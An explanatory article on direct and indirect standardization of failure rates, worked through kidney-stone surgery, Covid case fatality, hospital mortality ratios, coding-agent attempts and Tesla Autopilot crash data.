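# Adjusting intervention and failure rates for differing task mixes

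## Why an overall failure rate depends on the mix of tasks

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the amount of work in which they could have happened. People use these rates to compare automated systems with each other, with human workers, or with their own earlier versions. The rate might be crashes per million miles for a self-driving car, or failed tasks per hundred attempts for a coding agent, a program that writes and changes software largely on its own. Some rates instead count interventions, which are occasions when a person stops, corrects or takes over from an automated system.

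An overall failure rate depends on how well the system does each kind of task and how many tasks of each kind it gets. Somebody who drives only on empty freeways will probably crash less often per mile than an equally careful driver in a city center, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the freeway driver is better. The same mistake is much harder to notice when a safety report opens with a single percentage.

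Epidemiologists have long had the same problem with death rates, because an old population has more deaths than a young one even when its people are no less healthy for their age. They therefore compare people of the same age and, if they need a single figure, combine the results using a common set of weights, which they call standardization. *Indirect standardization* (Gianicolo, Blettner and Stang, 2026) describes it as one of the oldest statistical techniques in epidemiology. The same arithmetic applies to other groupings and outcomes. A comparison of two kidney operations from the 1980s shows all of it, with real counts small enough to check by hand.

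### A crude rate is a weighted average

Exposure is the amount of work over which events are counted, measured in units such as miles, tasks, chats, sessions or patients treated. In studies of disease it is usually measured in person-years, so ten people followed for one year count the same as one person followed for ten. The crude rate is all events divided by all exposure, with no adjustment. The epidemiologist Miettinen, in *Crude, Adjusted, and Standardized Rates*, gives the example of a population that averaged 556,100 people and had 14,000 deaths over the five years from 1949 to 1953. That is about 2.8 million person-years and a crude death rate of 5.0 per thousand person-years.

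A stratum is a group of tasks or conditions similar enough to compare directly, such as freeway miles, bug fixes or men in their sixties. The stratum-specific rate is the event rate within one stratum, and the task mix is the share of all exposure that falls in each. Write dᵢ for the events in stratum i, nᵢ for the exposure there, and N for the total exposure. The stratum-specific rate is then rᵢ = dᵢ / nᵢ, the share of the mix is wᵢ = nᵢ / N, and

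crude rate = Σ dᵢ / N = Σ (nᵢ / N) × (dᵢ / nᵢ) = Σ wᵢ × rᵢ

So the crude rate is an average of the stratum-specific rates, weighted by the task mix. This is an identity, so it holds without any assumption about the data. Miettinen treats it as fundamental to understanding rates, and most of what follows derives from it.

The crude rate therefore always lies between the lowest and highest stratum-specific rates, and its position between them depends only on the mix. For example, an imaginary system that fails on 2% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones has a crude failure rate of 3.8% if a tenth of its tasks are hard, and 7.4% if three tenths are. The crude rate nearly doubles even though the system is just as reliable on each type of task.

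### Two operations for kidney stones

In *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986) looked for the most successful and cost-effective way to remove kidney stones. Two of their groups, each of 350 patients, are relevant here. One group had open surgery (treatment A), in which the surgeon exposes the kidney. The other had percutaneous nephrolithotomy (treatment B), in which the surgeon extracts the stone through a small incision with a telescopic instrument. A treatment counted as a success if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months.

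Open surgery succeeded in 273 patients (78%) and keyhole surgery in 289 (83%). Keyhole surgery was also cheaper, at an estimated £1,861 against £3,500. On these figures, open surgery seems to have little advantage over keyhole surgery.

*Confounding* (Bottou, 2018) splits the same patients by stone size, and its counts add up to the totals that Charig and colleagues reported. Each failure count below is the number of patients minus the number of successes.

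| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, open surgery: successes | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| A, open surgery: failures | 6 (6.9%) | 71 (27.0%) | 77 (22.0%) |
| B, keyhole surgery: successes | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |
| B, keyhole surgery: failures | 36 (13.3%) | 25 (31.3%) | 61 (17.4%) |

Open surgery did better on small stones. It also did better on large stones. It did worse on all stones together.

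The explanation lies in who got which operation. As Bottou recounts, doctors tried to spare patients the complications of open surgery unless their stones were very large. Large stones therefore made up 75% of the open-surgery group and only 23% of the keyhole group, and both operations fail much more often on large stones. Putting the two mixes into the formula for a crude rate gives

A: 0.249 × 6.9% + 0.751 × 27.0% = 22.0%

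B: 0.771 × 13.3% + 0.229 × 31.3% = 17.4%

The crude failure rate for open surgery mostly reflects large stones, while the crude rate for keyhole surgery mostly reflects small ones. If the keyhole surgeons had treated the open-surgery patients and failed at their usual rate for each size of stone, their overall failure rate would have been 26.8% instead of 17.4%. The harder mix of patients therefore adds 9.4 percentage points to the gap between open and keyhole surgery. Open surgery's better results with those patients subtract 4.8 points, leaving the 4.6-point difference that makes it look worse.

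Statisticians call this confounding. Charig (1995), in *Confounding and Simpson's paradox*, a letter about a later analysis of the kidney-stone data, quotes that analysis's definition, under which confounding occurs when a third variable is strongly associated with both the exposure and the outcome. "Exposure" here means the treatment a patient had, not an amount of work. The third variable is stone size, which influenced both the choice of operation and the chance of success.

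### When a comparison can reverse

In Simpson's paradox, one option does better in every stratum, but the other does better in the crude rates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), Karl Pearson and Udny Yule described the phenomenon around 1900, and it is named after a short paper that Edward Simpson published in 1951. The kidney stone comparison reverses when the groups are combined, but in Simpson's own example the advantage only disappears. A treatment helps both men (61% recover with it, 57% without) and women (44% with it, 40% without), yet in the two sexes together exactly half recover with or without it.

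The crude comparison can reverse the comparison within strata only if the groups differ in their mix of tasks and the strata differ in difficulty.

If the two operations had treated the same mix of stones, open surgery would have had the better crude rate. It was better by 6.4 points for small stones and 4.3 points for large ones, and the gap between the crude rates would have been an average of those two gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the general theorem that no reversal can occur if the factor that divides the strata is uncorrelated with the treatment. Random assignment protects a large trial from reversal because it gives both groups about the same mix.

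Now suppose that the mixes differ but keyhole surgery fails on 20% of small stones and 20% of large ones. Its crude rate is then 20% whatever its mix. If open surgery fails on fewer than 20% of each, its crude rate is below 20% whatever its mix, so the comparison cannot reverse. The same argument works with the operations exchanged. Any reversal between two strata therefore requires them to differ in difficulty for both groups, as Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021) prove in *Simpson's Paradox*.

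The two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The two systems' ranges of failure rates must also overlap, meaning that the better system does worse on hard tasks than its rival does on easy ones. Open surgery failed on 27.0% of large stones and keyhole surgery on 13.3% of small ones, so the ranges overlap. If open surgery had failed on only 10% of large stones, no allocation of patients could have made it look worse overall. When the ranges do overlap, some allocation will always produce a reversal, a result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to the statistician Yashaswini Mittal.

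With the keyhole group unchanged, open surgery would have had the higher crude failure rate if more than about 52% of its patients had large stones. The actual share was 75%, well above that threshold.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in which at most about 3% of randomly generated tables contain a reversal. This is somewhat reassuring for data in which nobody chose who got what, but much less so when somebody allocates the work by difficulty, as the doctors did, because deliberate allocation creates the imbalance that a reversal needs. Even without a reversal, a difference in mix can double an advantage or hide half of it, and then nothing in the crude figures looks odd enough to prompt a check.

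Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay construct an endless sequence of tables, each adding data to the one before, in which a reversal appears, vanishes, appears in the opposite direction, vanishes again, and so on. The sequence is artificial, but it is a reason to be cautious about any running total when the kind of work being added keeps changing.

### Direct standardization

The simplest remedy is stratification, which means comparing the systems within each stratum without combining the results. This works well for the kidney stone data, which has only two strata, both favoring the same treatment. With forty strata, some favoring one system and some the other, most readers will also want a single number.

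Direct standardization applies each system's stratum-specific rates to one common task mix, the standard mix, and compares the results. AIHW's *Age-standardised rate* (2005), an entry in the data dictionary of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, gives the formula as

standardized rate = Σ (rᵢ × Pᵢ) / Σ Pᵢ

where rᵢ is the studied group's rate in stratum i and Pᵢ is the size of that stratum in the standard population. A natural standard for the kidney stones, though not the only possible one, is all 700 patients together: 357 with small stones and 343 with large.

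If all 700 patients had open surgery, we would expect 357 × 6/87 = 24.6 failures among those with small stones and 343 × 71/263 = 92.6 among those with large ones. The total is 117.2 failures, or 16.7%. If they all had keyhole surgery, we would expect 357 × 36/270 = 47.6 and 343 × 25/80 = 107.2, a total of 154.8, or 22.1%. With the same mix of stone sizes, the failure rate for open surgery is 5.4 percentage points lower than for keyhole surgery, or 0.76 times as high.

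The 16.7% and 22.1% are standardized rates, which HealthKnowledge, a British teaching site for public health, describes as weighted averages for use in comparisons, not actual rates. They are useful for deciding which operation is better, but a hospital planning its budget should look at the crude rate, because that describes the failures it will have to deal with.

Standardization also doesn't remove the uncertainty due to chance. The usual formula for the sampling error of a difference gives a 95% interval for the adjusted gap that runs from about 1 point in favor of keyhole surgery to about 12 points in favor of open surgery. The interval for the crude gap includes zero too. It is therefore safer to conclude that the crude figures gave no good reason to think open surgery was worse than to conclude, as textbooks tend to, that it was better. The adjustment also accounts only for the factor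 it uses, and Bottou mentions another that might have mattered, which is whether an experienced surgeon was available.

The direct method requires each system to have done enough work in every stratum to have a trustworthy rate there, which is a severe requirement in practice. *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio* (Pouw, Peelen and colleagues, 2013), a study of how to compare death rates between hospitals, gives the example of a hospital with five patients in some category, none of whom died. The hospital's rate in that category is 0%, which means very little, but the direct method would multiply it by the number of such patients in the standard population. If the hospital has no patients in the category, it has no rate to multiply and the calculation cannot be done.

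### Indirect standardization

Indirect standardization avoids the difficulty by borrowing rates from elsewhere. It applies a reference group's stratum-specific rates to the studied system's own task mix, which gives the number of events to expect if the system had performed like the reference group on the work it actually did. In the notation of AIHW,

expected events E = Σ (Rᵢ × pᵢ)

observed-to-expected ratio = C / E

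where Rᵢ is the reference group's rate in stratum i, pᵢ is the studied group's exposure there, and C is the number of events that the studied group actually had. When the events are deaths, epidemiologists call the ratio the standardized mortality ratio. A ratio above 1 means more events than expected, and a ratio below 1 means fewer. Many publications multiply it by 100.

In this example, open surgery is the studied group and keyhole surgery is the reference. If we apply the keyhole failure rates to the patients who had open surgery, we expect 87 × 36/270 = 11.6 failures among the small stones and 263 × 25/80 = 82.2 among the large ones, or 93.8 in total. Open surgery had 77 failures. The observed-to-expected ratio is 77 / 93.8 = 0.82, so open surgery failed 18% less often than keyhole surgery would have with the same patients.

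Some agencies prefer to publish a rate, so they multiply the ratio by the reference group's crude rate, which here gives 0.82 × 17.4% = 14.3%. Readers can compare this figure with the 17.4% for keyhole surgery, but not with the 16.7% from the direct method, because the 14.3% and 16.7% figures are based on different mixes.

The calculation uses only open surgery's total number of failures and the sizes of its strata, not its stratum-specific rates, so it is steadier when some strata are small. *The STDRATE Procedure*, part of the SAS documentation, recommends it when the studied population's stratum-specific rates might not be reliable. In the kidney-stone data, open surgery's rate for small stones rests on six failures. If bad luck had made it eight, the ratio from the direct method would have risen from 0.76 to 0.81, because that method applies the rate from those few patients to a group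 of 357. The observed-to-expected ratio would have risen only from 0.82 to 0.84.

Gianicolo and colleagues work through a larger case, with person-years as the exposure. Between 2013 and 2017, men in Cali, Colombia, had 21.5 new cases of stomach cancer per 100,000 person-years, and men in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia had 22.9. Although the crude ratio is 0.94, Cali had the higher rate in every age group from 20 upwards, usually by a factor of about two. The crude ratio is below 1 because two thirds of Cali's person-years belong to men under 40, who hardly ever get the disease, against 45% in the German state. At the German rates for each age group, Cali would have had roughly 635 cases. It had 1,216, or 1.91 times as many.

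### Why the two methods give different ratios

For the kidney stones, the direct method gave a ratio of failure rates of 0.76 and the indirect method gave 0.82, and neither is an error. Gianicolo and colleagues argue that the names are misleading, because both methods compute a weighted sum of stratum-specific rates and differ only in where the weights come from. The direct method takes them from a chosen standard population, and the indirect method takes them from the studied group itself. They confirm this for Cali by running the direct method with Cali's own person-years as the standard, which again gives 1.91. They would like authors to drop both names and state the source of the weights.

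Direct standardization gives the observed-to-expected ratio for open surgery when the open-surgery patients are the standard mix. The keyhole patients could equally well be the standard.

| Patients used as the standard mix | Share of large stones | Failure rate, open surgery (A) | Failure rate, keyhole surgery (B) | Ratio A/B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keyhole patients | 23% | 11.5% | 17.4% | 0.66 |
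| All 700 patients | 49% | 16.7% | 22.1% | 0.76 |
| The open-surgery patients | 75% | 22.0% | 26.8% | 0.82 |

The ratio changes because open surgery has a larger advantage on small stones than on large ones. Its failure rate is 0.52 times that of keyhole surgery on small stones and 0.86 times on large stones. Each ratio in the last column is a weighted average of those two numbers, and it gets closer to 0.86 as the share of large stones in the standard mix increases. If open surgery had cut failures by the same proportion in both strata, all three rows would show the same ratio and the choice of method would not matter. Disagreement between the methods is therefore a sign that one system's advantage depends on the kind of task, and that the reader should go back to the separate strata.

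An observed-to-expected ratio uses the studied system's own mix, so it compares that system fairly with the reference, but ranking two systems by their ratios can be badly misleading when their mixes differ. Pouw and colleagues give an example in which two hospitals each admit 5,000 patients. At both, 3% of urgent patients and 4% of non-urgent patients die, so a patient's risk is the same at either hospital. The national reference rates are 6% and 2%. Hospital A admits 1,000 urgent and 4,000 non-urgent patients, and has 190 deaths where the national rates predict 140. Hospital B admits 4,000 urgent and 1,000 non-urgent patients, and has 160 deaths where they predict 260. Multiplied by 100, the ratios are 136 and 61. A league table based on these ratios would put Hospital A near the bottom and Hospital B near the top, whereas direct standardization gives them identical scores.

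The example is deliberately extreme, but the same paper also measures the effect in practice, across 61 Dutch hospitals. Pouw and colleagues recalculated each hospital's ratio using the average share of urgent admissions in place of its own. The ratios changed by between −2.6% and +5.5%, and no hospital moved into or out of the groups that did significantly better or worse than expected, even though the effect of urgency on mortality differed between hospitals in 19 of the 50 diagnostic groups. The changes were probably small partly because the hospitals had fairly similar patients, with urgent shares between 60% and 68% in half of the hospitals. The shares of large stones in the kidney operations, 23% and 75%, were much further apart, so it would be unwise to expect such small corrections there.

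The same reasoning applies to AI agents, with easy and hard tasks in place of small and large stones and two agents in place of the two operations. An agent that is assigned most of the hard tasks can have the higher overall failure rate even if it fails less often than the other agent on both kinds of task. An agent that is assigned only easy tasks is like the hospital in *Causal Confirmation Measures* that accepts only patients who are easy to treat, whose success rate will be high whether or not it is a good hospital. Either method can correct the comparison if both agents have done some tasks of each kind, but if one of them has never done a hard task, there is no failure rate on hard tasks to put into the formula for that agent.

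## Covid-19 deaths in Italy and China: what to adjust for, and to which standard

By 9 March 2020, 357 of Italy's 8,026 confirmed Covid-19 patients had died, a case fatality rate of 4.4%. In China's February figures, 1,023 of 44,672 confirmed patients had died, or 2.3%. Patients therefore seemed almost twice as likely to die in Italy. But von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf (2020), in *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates*, pointed out that no age group had a higher rate in Italy than in China. The table combines their four youngest groups, in which Italy had no deaths.

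| Age | Share of Italy's cases | Share of China's cases | Fatality rate, Italy | Fatality rate, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 11.1% | 27.3% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 40–49 | 11.1% | 19.2% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 50–59 | 18.1% | 22.4% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 60–69 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| 70–79 | 22.2% | 8.8% | 6.4% | 8.0% |
| 80 and over | 19.1% | 3.2% | 13.2% | 14.8% |
| All ages | 100% | 100% | 4.4% | 2.3% |

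People aged 70 and over made up 41% of Italy's cases and 12% of China's. Italy's older population explains only part of this difference, since people aged 80 and over were 7.5% of Italy's population but 19% of its confirmed cases. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that testing policy and contact between generations also played a part.

### Three standard mixes

To standardize to China's cases, we apply Italy's death rate in each age group to the Chinese patients in that group. For example, the 8,583 Chinese patients in their sixties would have had 216 deaths at the Italian rate. Chinese patients of all ages would have had 682 deaths, compared with the 1,023 that actually occurred. Italy's standardized rate is therefore 1.53%, against China's 2.29%. Allowing for sampling error with the usual formula, the gap is between about 0.5 and 1.0 percentage points.

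We could just as well use Italy's cases as the standard, or both countries' cases pooled. The next table shows the results for all three standards, and again with the Italian figures of 12 March.

| Standard mix | Italy, 9 March | China | Ratio | Italy, 12 March | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's cases | 1.53% | 2.29% | 0.67 | 2.05% | 2.29% | 0.90 |
| Both countries' cases | 1.97% | 2.79% | 0.71 | 2.94% | 3.02% | 0.97 |
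| Italy's cases | 4.45% | 5.56% | 0.80 | 5.89% | 5.48% | 1.07 |

On the 9 March figures, Italy's fatality rate is lower than China's whichever age mix we use, but how much lower depends on the mix. Italy's rate was 0.16 times China's for people in their fifties and 0.89 times China's for those aged 80 and over, so a standard population with more old people makes Italy's advantage look smaller.

No other standard could have changed the ranking on that date. If sᵢ is the share of the standard mix in stratum i, and rᵢ and Rᵢ are the two countries' rates there, then

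difference between the standardized rates = Σ sᵢ × (rᵢ − Rᵢ)

Because the shares cannot be negative, the weighted sum of the differences in brackets cannot favor China if none of the differences does. If some differences favor China and others favor Italy, the sum can favor either country, depending on how much weight the standard gives each stratum.

That happened three days later, on 12 March, when Italy had 13,317 cases and 785 deaths. Its fatality rate was still lower than China's for people under 70, but it had risen to 9.6% for people in their seventies and 17.0% for those aged 80 and over, both above the Chinese rates. Italy's adjusted fatality rate was therefore lower than China's using the Chinese age mix, but higher using the Italian one. Neither gap is large. The first is only just distinguishable from chance and the second is not, so the example is more useful for showing the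 arithmetic than for comparing the two countries.

The choice of standard affects when Italy's advantage appears to end. Von Kügelgen and colleagues follow the comparison until late May. With China's cases as the standard, they find that Italy's advantage turned into a disadvantage around mid-March, when reports described the health system in northern Italy as close to collapse. With Italy's own cases as the standard, the change had already come by 12 March. Some of the worsening may also come from the delay between illness and death. While an epidemic is growing fast, many confirmed patients fell ill only recently, and some who will die have not yet died, so early fatality rates are too low.

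When different standards lead to different conclusions, Curtin and Klein advise against summarizing at all in *Direct Standardization (Age-Adjusted Death Rates)*, guidance from the US National Center for Health Statistics. They cite a comparison by the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa of white men in metropolitan and other US counties in 1960. The metropolitan death rates were lower below the age of 40 and higher above it, so a single adjusted figure would describe neither group properly.

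This is good advice for a published ranking, but it seems too strict for someone with a particular population in mind. Von Kügelgen and colleagues imagine Spain deciding whether to copy the Italian or the Chinese approach, and point out that Spain should weight the age groups by its own cases. Similarly, a company choosing between two coding agents can standardize to the tasks it expects to give them. If one agent is better at bug fixes and the other at new features, the answer may hold only for that company, which will have to repeat the calculation if its work changes.

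### Where the methods came from

The two methods date from an argument over how to compare districts, which Keiding and Clayton (2014) recount in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*. In December 1843 the reformer Edwin Chadwick told the Statistical Society of London that the crude death rate was a poor guide to how long people lived in different places, and proposed using the average age at death instead. The actuary F. G. P. Neison replied at the next meeting, in January, that this was no better, because no two districts have the same distribution of ages. A district full of young families will have a low average age at death even if it is healthy.

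Neison suggested calculating what the average age at death in each district would be if the district had the same population as the metropolis, which is direct standardization. He also mentioned applying the same death rates to different populations, which is indirect standardization. He apparently came up with both methods over Christmas. Actuaries had used the indirect method in the eighteenth century, but Keiding and Clayton found no sign that Neison knew of the actuaries' work.

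William Farr, who worked on England's official statistics, regularly used expected deaths in the 1850s. His reference was the death rates of the "healthy districts", those with at most 17 deaths a year per thousand people, so his expected count was the number of deaths a place would have had if it were as healthy as those districts. The definition was slightly odd because it relied on crude death rates, which meant a district could qualify partly by having a young population. In 1883 William Ogle made direct standardization routine in the same office, with the 1881 census as the standard. Statisticians from several countries argued at a number of international meetings about which age distribution everyone should use.

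### Comparing two observed-to-expected ratios

Farr's approach makes it natural to rank districts by their ratios of observed to expected deaths. The statistician Udny Yule objected in 1934 that such ratios are not comparable with each other. According to Keiding and Clayton, he called the indirect method "hardly a method of standardisation at all".

Earlier, two hospitals with identical death rates received ratios of 136 and 61. Such ratios can also rank groups in the wrong order. *Rates and Rate Standardization*, a chapter in a handbook from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), gives an invented example comparing two groups of workers, with expected deaths taken from the same general population.

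| | Aged 20–44 | Aged 45–64 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1: observed / expected | 100 / 200 = 0.50 | 1,600 / 800 = 2.00 | 1,700 / 1,000 = 1.70 |
| Group 2: observed / expected | 80 / 120 = 0.67 | 180 / 60 = 3.00 | 260 / 180 = 1.44 |

Group 1 has the lower death rate at both ages, by 25% for the younger workers and 33% for the older ones. Yet its overall ratio is higher, 1.70 against 1.44.

A group's overall ratio is the average of its stratum ratios, weighted by its own expected deaths. Older workers account for 80% of expected deaths in Group 1 but 33% in Group 2, and in both groups they do worse than the general population. Dividing one overall ratio by the other therefore mixes up how the groups perform with how old they are, so Simpson's paradox reappears despite an adjustment meant to remove it.

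The problem disappears if the groups have similar mixes, or if each group's rates are the same multiple of the reference rates in every stratum. IARC notes that in practice the direct and indirect methods usually give very similar figures. But neither condition can be checked from the two overall ratios alone, so it is safer to follow a technical note from the New Jersey Department of Health and compare indirectly standardized rates with the reference population's rate, not with each other. If one report compares agent A with human workers on A's tasks, and another compares agent B with human workers on B's tasks, we cannot tell from the two ratios which agent is better.

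### Which differences to adjust for

So far we have assumed that adjusting for age makes sense. Whether it does depends on what we want to know, so we cannot decide from the numbers alone.

*Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) gives an example with 80 patients. Of the 40 who took a drug, 50% recovered, compared with 40% of the 40 who did not. But the recovery rate was lower with the drug among both men (60% against 70%) and women (20% against 30%). The drug looked better overall because three quarters of the patients who took it were men, who recovered more often with or without it. Taking the drug cannot change a patient's sex, so in this example the separate figures for men and women are the right ones to use, and the drug is harmful.

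The same numbers could instead describe patients grouped by whether their blood pressure was low or high after treatment. If the drug works by lowering blood pressure, it moves more patients into the group that tends to recover, and comparing only patients with the same blood pressure would leave out this benefit. The combined figures are then the right ones to use, provided nothing else influenced who took the drug.

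To tell the two situations apart, Pearl draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and applies what he calls the back-door criterion. A single variable is enough to adjust for if

1. it is not a consequence of the treatment, and
2. it blocks every path between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment.

The second condition concerns paths that make treatment and outcome correlate without one causing the other. In the first version of the drug example, sex influences both who takes the drug and who recovers, so it is a confounder, like stone size in the kidney operations. Blood pressure after treatment is a mediator, meaning that the treatment affects the outcome through it. We should adjust for confounders, but not for a mediator if we want to know the total effect.

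In the Covid comparison, von Kügelgen and colleagues treat age as a mediator. The country influences the ages of the people who become confirmed cases, and their age influences whether they die. The country also influences deaths in other ways, such as through its hospitals. This gives them three different quantities for a change from China to Italy:

- The total effect is +2.2 percentage points, which is simply the difference between the crude rates.
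- The direct effect is −0.8 points. It comes from keeping China's mix of ages and switching to Italy's rates at each age.
- The indirect effect is +3.3 points. It comes from keeping China's rates and switching to Italy's mix of ages.

The answer to "is Italy worse?" therefore depends on whether the question is about the outcome of the whole epidemic among confirmed cases or about how patients of a given age fared. Reading the figures as effects of the country also requires that no unrecorded factor influences both the country and the deaths, or both the ages and the deaths. The authors acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, though only the causal interpretation needs it, not the arithmetic of standardization.

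The direct and indirect effects add up to 2.5 points and not 2.2, because Italy's advantage itself varies with age. Kitagawa had dealt with this in 1955 by measuring each part at the average of the two populations. With wᵢ and Wᵢ for the shares of Italy's and China's cases in each age group, her formula is

difference in crude rates = Σ ½(wᵢ + Wᵢ)(rᵢ − Rᵢ) + Σ ½(rᵢ + Rᵢ)(wᵢ − Wᵢ)

The first sum is the part due to rates, and the second is the part due to the mix. For Italy and China, they are −0.9 and +3.1 points, which add up to 2.2.

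The same formula can explain a change over time. In *Monitoring trends and differences in COVID-19 case-fatality rates using decomposition methods*, Dudel, Riffe and colleagues (2020) applied it to Italy's case-fatality rate, which rose from about 4% in early March to 14% at the end of June. Over 90% of the rise came from higher fatality within age groups. Germany's rate rose from 1.8% to 4.6% between 21 March and 30 June, but almost 99% of that change came from a shift towards older people among the cases. The crude rates alone show only that fatality rose in both countries.

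Adjusting for a mediator makes sense if we care about the direct effect. Von Kügelgen and colleagues mention the University of California at Berkeley, which in 1973 admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. Women tended to apply to departments that rejected a larger share of their applicants. The relevant comparison for deciding whether admissions staff had discriminated was within departments, where there was a small bias in favor of women.

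If a manager sends the hard tasks to one AI agent and the easy ones to another, task difficulty is a confounder, and we should adjust for it. But people may also bring harder tasks to a new agent because they have found that it can handle them. Difficulty is then partly a consequence of the agent. If we adjust for it, we can still learn how well the agent does each kind of task, but not how many more or fewer failures users will see after switching to it.

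### A stratum that the agent creates

The number of steps an agent takes may be a misleading measure of difficulty, even though logs record it automatically and hard tasks often take longer. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that coding agents' failed attempts were between 12.6% and 82.5% longer than their successful ones, depending on the agent and the set of tasks.

But the agent determines how many steps it takes. Suppose agent A finishes easy tasks in ten steps and agent B takes forty. Among attempts of more than thirty steps, nearly all of A's will be at hard tasks, while B's will include many at easy ones. A could look worse in that stratum even if it is better at every task.

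Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, could separate the agent from the task because they had data on 9,374 attempts by 19 coding agents at the same 500 software bugs. An agent's failures tended to be longer than its own successes. But for the 416 bugs that some agents fixed and others did not, the successful attempts at a bug tended to be longer than the failed attempts at the same bug. This second comparison controls for the task but not for the agent, so it doesn't show that taking more steps helps. It does show that a long attempt can reflect a hard task or a thorough agent, and we can't tell which from the number of steps alone.

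In one of their examples, two agents spent 37 and 36 steps on a bug that needed a one-line fix. The first solved it with a single edit, while the second made many edits, 28 of them with syntax errors, and failed. Strata are safer if they use facts settled before the agent started, such as the type of request or the software project.

### How finely to divide the tasks

Even a legitimate stratum can be too broad. Keiding and Clayton describe an 1882 calculation by the Danish economist Harald Westergaard, who wanted to know whether doctors were healthier than other men. Between 1815 and 1870, 341 of the doctors in his data died. From national death rates by age, Westergaard expected 301 deaths, so doctors' mortality seemed 13% above normal. But the doctors had spent 80% of that time in Copenhagen and the provincial towns, where death rates were higher. When he used separate rates for the capital,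 the towns and the countryside, he expected 392 deaths, which put the doctors' mortality 13% below normal.

He recommended dividing the data further until the results stopped changing. That check is useful, but it can only detect recorded differences. For coding tasks, a natural stratum would be bugs with small fixes. In the data of Mehtiyev and Assunção, however, the bugs that needed at most ten changes in a single file include 25 that every agent solved and 12 that none did. The fixes were about the same size in both sets, and human annotators had judged that each of the 12 would take under an hour. An agent that was given more of those 12 would have a worse record on "small fixes" even if it were as capable as the others.

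Age groups in the Covid data have a similar weakness, because a confirmed case in one country may be milder than a confirmed case of the same age in another. In the extreme example of the cruise ship Diamond Princess, health workers carried out 3,063 tests on the 3,711 people aboard and found 619 cases, about half of them without symptoms. Three quarters of the 619 were 60 or over, but only 7 (1.1%) died. Countries that mainly tested people who were already seriously ill would have had higher death rates at every age, whatever the quality of their hospitals. Adjusting for age cannot correct for that, so even the gap of 9 March is weak evidence about medical care.

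The obvious response is to use more strata, but this leaves fewer cases in each one. In another invented example from IARC, a study group has 20 deaths, one of them in a stratum for people aged 85 and over. That stratum contains a single person-year, so its death rate is 100%. The direct method applies this rate to the 210 people of that age in the standard population, and the group's overall death rate is then 1.24 times the standard one. If that one person had survived, the ratio would have been 0.78.

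The formula for sampling error shows where the trouble comes from. If the shares sᵢ add up to 1, then

standard error of a directly standardized rate = √( Σ sᵢ² × dᵢ / nᵢ² )

where dᵢ is the number of events in a stratum and nᵢ the exposure there. A stratum does the most damage if it has a large share of the standard mix and very little exposure in the data. A small number of events does not always matter so much. Italy had only 3 deaths among its 1,453 patients in their fifties on 9 March, and China's mix gives that age group a weight of 22%. Doubling the 3 deaths to 6 would still have raised Italy's standardized rate by less than 0.05 points, because so many patients stood behind them.

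Curtin and Klein suggest, as a very rough guideline, having at least 25 deaths in total before calculating an adjusted rate, and combining several years or neighboring areas if there are fewer. For an agent, one could similarly wait for more data or merge similar kinds of task, though merging may hide the differences in difficulty that the strata were meant to separate. Neither option helps with a kind of task that the agent never receives, as in the customer service case later on.

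## Tesla's Autopilot: a 43% advantage that shrinks to 10%

In 2018 Tesla began publishing quarterly reports on how often its cars crashed. Each report gave the average number of miles between crashes with Autopilot on and with it off. Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. It looked much safer in every report, but drivers used it mainly on freeways, where cars crash less often per mile whether Autopilot is on or off.

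The obvious remedy is to compare only freeway miles, but Tesla's reports gave neither crashes nor miles by road type. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) therefore used figures from other sources to adjust for road type. For the eleven quarters from July 2018 to March 2021, it compared Autopilot with Teslas whose drivers had only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. Autopilot's crash rate was on average 43% lower before the adjustment and 10% lower after it.

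### Borrowing the missing numbers

Goodall took the share of each group's driving that was on freeways from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, which recorded trips in 28 instrumented cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. He counted roads with a speed limit of 55 mph or more as freeways. These roads made up 93% of the Autopilot miles and 30% of the other miles.

To estimate how much more often cars crash on other roads than on freeways, he also used SHRP 2, a US study that recorded about 3,500 people driving their own cars between 2012 and 2014. Its drivers had 386 severe or police-reportable crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 776 elsewhere, or 2.01 times as many. Goodall assumed this ratio also held for Teslas, with or without Autopilot, even if their absolute rates differed.

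He put the crash rate on freeways at 0.58 times the SHRP 2 rate for all roads, and the rate elsewhere at 1.17 times. Tesla's figures for the first quarter of 2021 work out to 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot.

1. The relative rate for Autopilot's own mix of roads is 0.93 × 0.58 + 0.07 × 1.17 = 0.621. We would therefore expect 38% fewer crashes per mile than on an average mix even if Autopilot made no difference.
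2. Dividing the reported rate by this figure gives 23.9 / 0.621 = 38.5.
3. Multiplying 38.5 by the two relative rates gives 22.3 crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 45.0 elsewhere.
4. The standard mix is that of SHRP 2, with 28% of miles on freeways. The adjusted rate is 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 45.0 = 38.6.

The same steps for the comparison group hardly change its rate, because its mix was already close to the standard.

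| First quarter of 2021, crashes per 100 million miles | Autopilot | Active safety only |
|---|---|---|
| Reported rate | 23.9 | 48.8 |
| Implied rate on freeways | 22.3 | 28.5 |
| Implied rate elsewhere | 45.0 | 57.5 |
| Rate at the standard mix | 38.6 | 49.5 |

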